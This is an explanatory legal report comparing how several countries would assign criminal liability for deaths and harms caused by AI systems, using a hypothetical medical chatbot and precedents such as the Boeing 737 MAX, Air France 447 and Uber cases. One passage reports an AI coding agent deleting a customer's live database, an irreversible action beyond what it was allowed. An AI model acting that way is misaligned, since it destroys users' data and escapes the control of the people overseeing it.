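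The decree adds article 437-bis to the Criminal Code. The new article punishes anyone who omits the technical safety measures or human oversight required for a high-risk AI system and so endangers life or safety, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The sentence is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to state security. Unlawfully altering such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten if state security is at risk.

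*Intelligenza artificiale* (Rinaldini, 2026) describes the offence as the government drafted it in June. The draft covered designing, training, producing, selling and professionally using an AI system. Nobody had to be hurt, but the omission had to have created a concrete danger, so a missing document or a formal breach of EU rules was not enough. The draft punished gross negligence as well as intent, but with a sentence a sixth to a third lower. Before adopting the decree, the government added a separate rule for professional users who intentionally leave out human oversight.

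The EU's AI Act defines "high-risk" in a way that excludes many systems. The definition covers AI in products that need outside safety checks before sale, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. A chatbot sold to recommend drug doses might qualify as a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot asked about methotrexate probably would not, even though its answer could be equally dangerous.

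The offence may also have little effect at first. noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into other products. Italy coordinated its penalties with the new dates to avoid punishing companies for omitting measures that the EU does not yet require.

Companies can also be liable for the offence. Rinaldini lists fines and a possible ban on government contracts as penalties, but the government decided against closing companies down completely. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* stresses that an isolated error by an algorithm does not make a company liable. Someone working for the company must have committed the crime in its interest or to its advantage, for example by cutting the cost of safety checks or rushing a system to market.

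Lawyers call this kind of crime an *endangerment offence*. The prosecutor must connect the missing safeguard to a danger, which is easier than connecting it to a particular death. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* discusses a broader version that would punish the release of a system with unlimited capacity to learn and insufficient safeguards, even if it endangered no one. Courts would not have to consider causation, but the law might also punish harmless releases and discourage useful research. Italy's requirement of a concrete danger avoids much of this problem. Rinaldini still worries that judges, looking back after an accident, will treat honest technical mistakes as gross negligence.

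### Conditional intent and recklessness

American recklessness and European conditional intent both apply to people who know they are taking a risk, but only conditional intent requires them to have accepted the harm. In Germany, a defendant meets this requirement if she resigned herself to the possibility of another person's death to get what she wanted.

Homicide is intentional rather than negligent if the defendant accepted that someone might die. Negligent homicide carries at most five years in prison, while intentional homicide normally carries at least five. Murder, which requires a further element such as greed or a method that endangers the public, carries a life sentence.

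German judges infer whether a defendant accepted the harm mainly from how dangerous the conduct was and what the defendant knew. In 2016 two men raced through central Berlin, ignoring red lights, and one of them hit another car and killed its driver. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the murder conviction of the man who hit the car. An American court could also have convicted him of murder, without finding that he accepted the death, because most states treat extremely reckless killing as murder.

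Dutch law also considers the size of the risk. According to Law & More, conditional intent requires knowingly accepting a considerable risk. In 2005 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a man with HIV who has unprotected sex does not normally meet this test, because the chance of infection from such contact is too low. A chatbot that gives one fatal answer in a million conversations would pose an even smaller risk to each user. The developer may be nearly certain that someone will die, but it is unclear whether a Dutch court would add up the risks to all users.

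Lawyers disagree about how much someone must know about an AI system's risks to count as having accepted them. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* cites the German scholar Susanne Beck, who doubts that knowing in general that a system could do damage is enough for intent. Law & More argue that releasing an unexplainable system where it can cause serious harm may itself amount to accepting the risk. Beck's view seems safer when a developer has had only general warnings that language models make mistakes, since otherwise every developer would be close to intending every fatal error. A test report showing lethal methotrexate doses is much stronger evidence of intent, because the manager who reads it knows what the harm would be and how it would happen.

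### Careless damage to data, money and reputation

Germany, France, Italy and Japan all require intent for serious crimes unless a statute provides otherwise. Most of the exceptions, which allow punishment for carelessness, cover death, injury, or dangers such as fire that threaten many people. The Model Penal Code, by contrast, requires prosecutors to prove only recklessness when a statute names no mental state.

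In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. In Germany, deleting someone else's data is a crime only if it is done intentionally, so a developer whose careless design let an agent do this would not have committed that crime. Developers are also generally not criminally liable if their carelessness leads an AI financial adviser to lose someone's savings, because fraud requires intent, or leads a chatbot to falsely call someone a murderer. The victims may still be able to claim damages.

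Italy drew a similar line in its new AI laws. The draft of article 437-bis punished gross negligence where life or safety was in danger. Law 132 also made it a crime to spread deceptive AI-generated images, videos or voices of someone without their consent, but Rinaldini notes that prosecutors must prove intent. A company that lets users make such deepfakes through carelessness alone does not commit this crime.

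Laws that punish careless handling of data with prison are uncommon, and most such carelessness leads at worst to fines from a regulator. In France, however, carelessly disclosing personal data in a way that damages someone's reputation or privacy can bring up to three years in prison. A French prosecutor could consider that offence if a chatbot leaked patients' records.

### When the user acts last

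Even where ordinary negligence is a crime, prosecutors must prove that it caused the harm. This includes showing that the victim would have lived if the defendant had taken proper care. In *R v Broughton* (2020), a man gave his girlfriend a hallucinogenic drug at a music festival and failed to get help as her condition worsened. A medical expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%. The English Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction because that left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway.

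This standard is hard to meet when a model can answer the same question differently each time. The prosecution would have to prove that a test would have revealed the methotrexate error, that the company would have fixed it and that the patient would then have received a safe answer. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* adds that the critical mistake is difficult to identify because many people and departments contribute to a system. A company may be easier to convict if it keeps detailed logs.

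The user's own decision can also break the legal connection between the carelessness and the death. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the other man had made a free and informed choice to inject himself. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1984 for a man who supplied syringes to a friend.

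The patient who takes methotrexate every day because the chatbot misled him about the dose has not made an informed choice, so his decision should not protect the developer. Someone who asks how to combine two illegal drugs and takes them after a clear warning is much closer to *Kennedy*. Children and people in a mental health crisis are harder cases because they may not be able to choose freely. A German court would consider whether the user could understand the danger and whether the defendant knew more about it than the user did.

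A supplier who stays involved can still become responsible. In *R v Evans* (2009), a woman had supplied heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister, saw the signs of an overdose and didn't call an ambulance. The Court of Appeal upheld her manslaughter conviction because she had helped create a danger that she knew, or should have known, had become life-threatening. By analogy, prosecutors might argue that a company must act when a user who has followed its chatbot's advice describes symptoms of poisoning. But they would have to identify people at the company who knew or should have known about the conversation.

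When the user kills somebody else, German courts have convicted people who carelessly made the crime possible. After a 17-year-old shot and killed 15 people in and around Winnenden in 2009, a court convicted his father of negligent homicide because he had left a pistol unlocked in a wardrobe. A gunman who killed nine people in Munich in 2016 had found his gun through an internet forum. In 2018 another court went further and sentenced the forum's operator to six years in prison for aiding illegal arms dealing and negligently causing the deaths.

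The Munich case is a closer precedent for AI companies than anything in the Florida investigation of OpenAI. The forum's operator was guilty of negligent homicide even though he didn't know the gunman or want anyone to die. But he had set up a section for trading weapons, which is very different from offering a general-purpose chatbot. A German prosecutor would have to show that the chatbot's developer also broke a duty of care and that a violent attack was a foreseeable result.

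Canadian courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a significant contributing cause, which it can still be when someone else's later act contributed to the harm. In *R v Maybin* (2012), two brothers had beaten a man unconscious in a bar, and a bouncer then hit him in the head. The Supreme Court held that the brothers could be guilty of manslaughter even if the bouncer struck the fatal blow, because further violence was foreseeable. A prosecution over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia would raise the same issue, as well as whether OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police.

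Usually only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, so a developer can be liable without being able to predict the exact words of a fatal answer. But courts can require strong evidence that an unusual danger was foreseeable. Japanese prosecutors declined to charge executives of TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, over the deaths of 44 people after the 2011 tsunami, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. TEPCO's own calculations in 2008 had suggested that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the executives' acquittals because the forecast behind those calculations was not reliable enough to make such a tsunami foreseeable. AI companies could make a similar argument about warnings that experts dispute.

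Past accidents make it much harder for a defendant to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. In 2010 a Tokyo court convicted the former president of the water-heater maker Paloma after carbon monoxide killed a student. Repairmen had bypassed the heater's safety device, but the company knew of earlier deaths with the same cause. AI developers will also find this argument harder to make as reports accumulate of people harming themselves or others after talking to chatbots.

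*AI Systems and Criminal Liability* would allow convictions even when an AI system behaves unpredictably, if the defendant has real control over the system and a legal duty to monitor it as it learns and stop it if it becomes dangerous. The article also considers applying to AI the principle of "permissible risk", under which societies tolerate some unavoidable risk from useful technologies such as cars. It is hard to decide how much risk to permit before anyone has much experience with the technology.

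### The six countries compared

The prison terms below are the maximums for the basic offences. The last column assumes that the prosecutor can prove causation.

| Country and offence | Fault required | Longest prison term | Is the methotrexate slip a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: criminal negligence causing death or bodily harm | Marked and substantial departure from reasonable care | Life for a death, 10 years for an injury | Unlikely |
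| England: gross negligence manslaughter | Gross breach of duty, with a serious and obvious risk of death | Life | Unlikely |
| Germany: negligent homicide and negligent bodily injury | Ordinary negligence | 5 years for a death, 3 for an injury | Possibly, for the employee |
| France: involuntary homicide | Ordinary negligence, but a more serious fault for individuals who cause death indirectly | 3 years, or 5 for deliberately breaking a specific safety duty | Possibly for the company, probably not for the employee |
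| Japan: professional negligence causing death or injury | Ordinary negligence | 5 years | Possibly, for the employee |
| Italy: negligent homicide | Ordinary negligence | 5 years | Possibly, for the employee |
| Italy: omitting safety measures for high-risk AI | Intent or, in the June draft, gross negligence | 5 years, or 8 if state security is at risk; less for gross negligence | Unlikely |

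## How does a company, rather than a person, become guilty?

A company has no mind of its own, so courts need rules for deciding whose acts and states of mind count as the company's. Lawyers call this *attribution*. It is fairly easy when one employee commits a crime at work, but harder when an AI system kills someone because several people each made a small mistake.

Suppose three teams work on the medical chatbot. The data team knows that some training documents confuse weekly and daily doses of methotrexate, but expects the testers to catch any errors. The testing team sees two wrong answers about methotrexate, but approves the model because it expects a filter to block dangerous doses. The product team has switched the filter off because it slowed the chatbot down, and thinks the model is accurate enough without it. The chatbot launches, and a patient dies. Anyone who knew all three facts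 would have stopped the launch, but nobody knew all three because the head of safety never gave the teams a way to share their findings.

If nobody on the three teams was grossly careless, Canada has the rule best suited to convicting the company, and England might convict it of corporate manslaughter. Germany could fine the company without a conviction. An American prosecutor would have to find one guilty person, probably the head of safety. Australia's federal rule fits the facts closely but doesn't apply to most deaths.

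### The United States needs a guilty employee

American federal courts hold a company guilty of any crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes the 1909 case against the New York Central railroad in which the Supreme Court established it.

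A company can be guilty because of a junior employee's crime, even if the employee acted partly for personal reasons. A Justice Department memo reproduced by the law firm Skadden gives the example of Automated Medical Laboratories, which argued that an employee of its subsidiary had broken the law out of personal ambition. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction in 1985 because the employee's career depended on the company doing well. Slabe points out that good safeguards are no defence, because the rule treats the company as having done whatever its employee did.

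A company can be guilty only if one of its employees is. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that the government must prove that at least one person satisfied every element of the offence, including the state of mind. A chatbot can't be that person, although some scholars want courts to treat an AI system as an employee.

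The head of safety might be guilty of criminally negligent homicide if she had a legal duty to act and her failure to connect the teams was a gross departure from reasonable care. This is normally a state crime, and many states have narrower rules than the federal courts for holding a company responsible for an employee's crime. The Model Penal Code, for example, generally makes a company guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated it. A head of safety is probably senior enough, but prosecutors would still have to prove every element of the crime against her.

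### Adding up what employees know

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to avoid this problem by adding together what different employees knew. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, from 1987. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report 31 of these withdrawals to the government. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rules, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

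The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up their work and shouldn't escape liability just because no single employee knew all the facts.

The case supports pooling less than it seems to. According to a witness, one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and deliberately didn't report one because the man was "a good customer". Nyquist and her colleagues therefore think the conviction rested on an individual's guilt. They find that courts have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty intention.

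In the case against Pacific Gas and Electric for breaching pipeline-safety rules, prosecutors told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could rely on the actions of all the company's employees. But at the trial in 2016, the judge told the jury that the company had acted wilfully only if an individual employee had.

Pooling would let a prosecutor say that the chatbot's developer knew about the bad documents, the wrong answers and the missing filter. But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and pooling wouldn't show that anyone saw the danger these facts created together. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, compares this to having a list of numbers but not yet adding them up. He criticises the law for treating either none of a company's information as knowledge or potentially all of it.

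The Bank of New England jury could also convict if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its reporting duties. The judge told jurors to consider how the bank had informed its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings. This approach is more promising for AI companies than pooling employees' knowledge, because it depends on how the company was run. But the appeals court approved it for a regulatory statute that imposed a specific duty. The approach might work if Congress required developers to report dangerous test results, but it is much less likely to work in a homicide case.

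The Justice Department is moving away from relying on pooled knowledge. Nyquist and her colleagues report that in December 2025 two senior officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. This policy has exceptions and doesn't bind the states. Courts are also reluctant to let a company escape liability by deliberately keeping its teams apart.

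### England's senior manager rule

English courts traditionally convicted a company of a crime requiring fault only if someone who was its "directing mind and will" was guilty. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was too junior to count.

The rule became even harder to satisfy in 2018, when a court considered fraud charges against Barclays over its dealings with Qatari investors. Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) explains that even the chief executive and finance director were not the bank's directing mind for these deals, because they lacked full authority to make them. The rule therefore favoured large companies with complicated structures and boards that knew little.

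Under a broader rule, which Parliament introduced for economic crimes in 2023, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of her authority, the company commits it too. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every criminal offence on 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the company's activities. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that this could include regional managers, heads of divisions and some project managers.

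Section 250 is broader than the American rule in that the manager doesn't have to intend to benefit the company. The law firm Slaughter and May warns that a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud in which a manager stole the company's own money. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, written before the rule became law, gives the example of a married manager who goes through a wedding with a business rival to bring their firms together. Read literally, the rule might make the company guilty of bigamy.

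Prosecutors are unlikely to bring such cases. By May 2026 they had not brought any under the 2023 version either, so courts have had no chance to decide who counts as a senior manager or what the limits of that person's authority are.

Section 250 probably wouldn't help much with the three teams. The head of safety is likely to be a senior manager, but she would have to be guilty of an offence herself. For gross negligence manslaughter, a serious risk of death would have to be obvious from what she knew, and she knew none of the three facts. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies, but Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) argues that a company can now be guilty of it through a senior manager. Judges may have to decide whether section 250 has revived the offence for companies.

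### Corporate manslaughter in England

The 2007 Act created a separate offence for deaths caused by bad management. Before then, a company could escape conviction even when many of its people had contributed to a disaster. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found the ferry's operator careless "from top to bottom", but the company's manslaughter trial collapsed because prosecutors couldn't prove the case against any sufficiently senior individual.

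Under the UK's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, prosecutors must show that the way an organisation managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The breach must fall "far below" what could reasonably be expected, and senior management must be responsible for a substantial part of it. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* confirm that no individual has to be guilty.

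This is the best English charge for the three teams. Prosecutors could argue that selling a medical chatbot without any way for staff to share safety warnings was a gross management failure. The jury could also consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged breaches of health and safety law, such as managers telling testers not to delay a launch. A conviction would be unlikely if the company had a sensible reporting system and one tester forgot to use it.

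The prosecution would still have to prove that better management would have saved the patient, and establish a duty of care. The Act covers duties that organisations owe when they supply goods or services, but as the Law Commission has noted, it is unclear whether a developer owes such a duty to the patients of a clinic that uses its model.

Kingsley Napley's recent examples mostly concern deaths at work, and none involves software. In 2022 a court fined the animal-feed company Greenfeeds £2 million after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. The judge found that the company had ignored repeated warnings. Sentencing guidelines suggest fines of £300,000 to £7.5 million, though very large organisations can be fined more. Judges can also order a company to fix the problem and publicise its conviction.

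### Failing to prevent fraud

Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 creates a *failure-to-prevent offence*, which makes an organisation guilty because it didn't stop someone else's crime. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe favours putting this burden of proof on companies because they hold the evidence about their own precautions.

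The offence doesn't cover deaths, and nobody on the three teams lied. It could apply if a salesperson lied to the clinic about whether the filter was working to win the contract. Even if the salesperson was too junior for section 250 to apply, the company would still need to show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such lies.

Prosecutors may use this offence as they have used the older one of failing to prevent bribery. The older offence has brought the UK Treasury more than £1 billion since 2015, according to a Serious Fraud Office lawyer whose remarks Red Lion Chambers summarised. That money came from deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company typically pays a penalty and accepts conditions to avoid a trial. These agreements are mostly limited to economic crimes, so prosecutors couldn't use one to settle a corporate manslaughter case.

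### Canada combines several people's carelessness

Canada changed its attribution rules after the explosion at the Westray mine in 1992. Under section 22.1 of Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), prosecutors can convict an organisation of a negligence offence in two steps:

1. They combine the conduct of two or more of its representatives, such as employees and contractors, and show that one person who had done all of it would have been guilty.
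2. They show that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers collectively, departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

Department of Justice Canada's *A Plain Language Guide* gives an example very close to the chatbot case. Three factory workers each switch off a different safety system, and each thinks the other two are still running. Their colleagues die in an accident that any one of the systems would have prevented. It may be that none of the three workers is guilty, but the company that owns the factory might be if it should have had a way to stop them acting independently.

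In the chatbot case, if one person had used the bad documents, approved the model after seeing fatal answers and switched off the filter, that person would probably be criminally negligent, which satisfies the first step. The second step depends mainly on the head of safety, whose precautions courts would compare with those of similar organisations. The case against the company would be strong if most developers kept a shared record of dangerous test results, but weaker if the whole industry was equally disorganised.

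Senior officers include anyone with an important role in setting policy or managing an important part of the organisation, even if they aren't executives. In a case described by the law firm Lavery, a court convicted the company CFG partly because the court considered the head mechanic a senior officer. The leader of a large AI safety team could also qualify.

This way of combining conduct applies only to negligence. For crimes requiring another kind of fault, such as fraud, section 22.2 requires at least one senior officer to be personally at fault and to intend to benefit the organisation. The officer can commit the crime, direct others to do so, or know about it and fail to take all reasonable measures to stop it. A prosecutor therefore couldn't combine the three teams' innocent beliefs into an intention to deceive the clinic.

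Canadian law sets no maximum fine for organisations convicted of the more serious offences. A judge who puts a company on probation can make it name a senior officer to oversee its new safety policies.

### Australia's corporate culture rule

Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further by allowing a company's culture to establish fault. A company can be guilty of a crime requiring intention, knowledge or recklessness if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it.

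The Code has a separate rule for negligence that fits the case of the three teams better. A court can add together the conduct of any number of employees, even if none of them was individually negligent. It can also find evidence of the company's negligence in the lack of an adequate system for passing information to the right people, which is almost exactly what went wrong at the chatbot's developer.

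However, the Code mainly covers federal crimes, and Australian states prosecute most homicides under their own laws. Several states have separate workplace manslaughter offences, and Victoria's can cover the deaths of members of the public as well as workers. A prosecutor there would have to show that the developer was criminally negligent and broke a workplace safety duty it owed the patient. It is uncertain whether a court would find such a duty when a patient uses a chatbot at home.

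The Law Commission considered the Australian and American approaches when it reviewed English law in 2022 but rejected both, according to Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022). The law firm agreed with rejecting the American rule because it thought the rule made companies guilty too easily and gave prosecutors too much discretion.

### Germany fines companies without convicting them

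German criminal law punishes only human beings, because guilt is considered personal. Companies can still face large fines under Section 30 of the Administrative Offences Act if someone in a leading position commits a crime or regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties or is meant to enrich it.

Section 130 creates one such regulatory offence. It applies when the people running a business intentionally or negligently fail to supervise it, and someone then commits a punishable breach of the business's duties. Prosecutors must show that proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much harder. They don't always have to identify the manager responsible.

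In the case of the three teams, prosecutors would still need to find a breach by someone at the company. This is easier in Germany than in England or Canada because ordinary negligence is enough for negligent homicide. The testers might have been negligent if they saw two fatal answers and didn't check that the filter was on. Management could then be liable for failing to arrange for warnings to be shared, and the company could be fined. If the head of safety negligently caused the death herself, section 30 could apply directly.

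The fines can be much larger than the basic maximum because authorities can also take away the profits a company made. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion for supervision failures connected with its manipulated diesel engines. Of that, €5 million was punishment, the maximum for negligence at the time, and €995 million removed the company's economic gains. An AI company that earned little from its medical chatbot would face a much smaller fine, even if the chatbot had caused several deaths.

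## How have prosecutors treated earlier deaths involving automated machines?

Prosecutors have dealt with only a few well-documented deaths involving automated machines, mostly aircraft and cars. Some countries punish ordinary carelessness and others usually don't, and these cases are a rough test of whether that difference matters in practice.

| Event | Deaths | Defendant | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
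| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Indonesia and Ethiopia, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Boeing | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Settlement in January 2021; judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |
| The same crashes | 346 | Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot | Wire fraud | Acquittal in March 2022 |
| Air France flight 447, Atlantic, 2009 | 228 | Airbus and Air France | Involuntary manslaughter | Acquittal in April 2023; conviction on appeal in May 2026 |
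| Air Algérie flight 5017, Mali, 2014 | 116 | Swiftair | Involuntary manslaughter | Conviction in September 2026 |
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | 1 | Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment in July 2023 |
| Tesla using Autopilot, California, 2019 | 2 | Kevin Aziz Riad, the driver | Vehicular manslaughter | No-contest plea; probation in June 2023 |
| Car with lane-keeping system, near Aschaffenburg, Germany, 2012 | 2 | Nobody at the manufacturer | None | No prosecution of the manufacturer |

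### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The 737 MAX had automated flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down to prevent a stall, a loss of lift that happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down, and the pilots couldn't regain control (Fortune, 2024).

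In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to MCAS, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The FAA, which was deciding how much training pilots needed, required only a short computer-based course. More extensive simulator practice could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to Koenig's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

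The fraud charge against Boeing required prosecutors to prove deliberate deception, but not that anyone at the company foresaw a crash. A federal manslaughter charge would have faced an obstacle regardless of fault, because both planes crashed outside the places that the federal manslaughter law covers. The decision to charge fraud is therefore poor evidence that American fault standards protected Boeing.

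Boeing admitted the facts and accepted a $2.5 billion settlement, and the US Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept its promises. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) lists $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' relatives and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, only about a tenth of the total.

The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. Koenig reports that a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud. He mainly argued that he was a scapegoat for wider failures at Boeing. Boeing had already signed a confession, so in the company's case prosecutors never had to prove to a jury that one of its employees was guilty.

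In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the fraud had directly harmed the people who died, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The ruling gave their families the legal rights of crime victims, including the right to confer with prosecutors. O'Connor didn't have to be sure of the link between the fraud and the deaths beyond reasonable doubt, as a jury in a homicide trial would.

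The settlement began to fail in January 2024, when a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. In May the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor.

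In May 2025 the Justice Department changed course and signed an agreement not to prosecute Boeing. Judge O'Connor had earlier said that Boeing's crime might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history" (Shepardson, *U.S. judge approves White House decision to drop Boeing criminal case*). In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious", since Boeing had confessed. He also objected that the agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. But the law didn't let him replace the prosecutors' view of the public interest with his own, so he dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025.

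The families asked the appeals court to intervene, but it refused on 31 March 2026, declined to rehear the case in May, and formally closed the matter on 18 June. Boeing has no conviction for the crashes. The appeals court described the 2025 deal as requiring $1.1 billion in fines, but according to Fortune (2025), that figure also includes compensation and safety spending. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a $444.5 million fund for the families was about to start making payments in September 2026.

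### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, without reliable speed readings, stalled the plane. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

Under article 121-3, French courts can convict a company for ordinary negligence, so prosecutors didn't need to prove that the company had lied. But investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, and when an appeals court ordered a trial anyway, the prosecutors asked for an acquittal.

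On 17 April 2023, a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found that both companies had been careless, but acquitted them because it found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Firstpost's *France* reports four careless acts by Airbus, including failing to replace a type of Pitot tube that seemed to freeze more often, and two by Air France. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports only one by Air France.

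The prosecutors appealed ten days later, although they had asked for the acquittal. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that they said they wanted the appeals procedure to run its full course. On appeal they argued for a conviction, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies.

The court's summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus:

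- The cockpit display didn't tell the crew within the first few seconds what had caused the failure.
- Airbus hadn't introduced a new procedure for recovering from a stall. Experts thought that the crew could still have saved the plane at 35,000 feet.
- It classified the loss of speed readings as "major" instead of "dangerous". The higher rating could have led to the planes being grounded.
- It was slow to warn airlines about the problem, which delayed better training.

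Air France had trained its pilots badly for this failure and hadn't learned enough from similar incidents its crews reported in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each fault contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. It rejected the companies' argument that only the pilots were to blame.

The two French courts disagreed mainly about causation. The appeal judges were willing to conclude that a properly informed and trained crew would have reacted correctly. Prosecutors could make a similar argument against suppliers of medical chatbots. A developer that learned of wrong methotrexate doses and was slow to warn clinics would resemble Airbus, and a clinic that ignored its own patients' complaints would resemble Air France. But pilots train to follow set procedures, and a judge would find it harder to predict what a patient at home would have done with a better warning.

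The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that this is a few minutes' revenue for either company. Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, so the convictions may be overturned. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the investigating judges, the trial prosecutors and the trial court had all reached the opposite conclusion.

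Four months later, on 28 September 2026, a Paris court convicted another airline, the Spanish company Swiftair, of involuntary manslaughter and fined it €225,000 (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026). A plane it owned had crashed in Mali in July 2014 on an Air Algérie flight, killing 116 people. Ice on the engines' pressure sensors had given the automatic throttle false readings, so it supplied too little power, and the crew failed to prevent a stall.

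### The Uber and Tesla drivers

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car was driving itself, with Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Vasquez was looking down just before the crash. Police concluded that she was streaming a television show on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

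The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. The Board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed.

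In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without explaining why in detail. State law didn't rule out a charge. In 2010 an Arizona appeals court had upheld a water company's conviction for negligent homicide over a death in a sewer tank. Prosecutors would still have had to connect Uber's failures to a sufficiently senior manager and show that they were a gross departure from reasonable care.

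A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment requires recklessness, which is normally harder to prove than negligence, but it doesn't require proof that the defendant caused a death.

The second case began on 29 December 2019, when a Tesla left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at about 74 miles per hour and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Tesla was using Autopilot, which steered and controlled its speed but couldn't yet stop for traffic lights. Autopilot required the driver to pay attention. The car's data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash.

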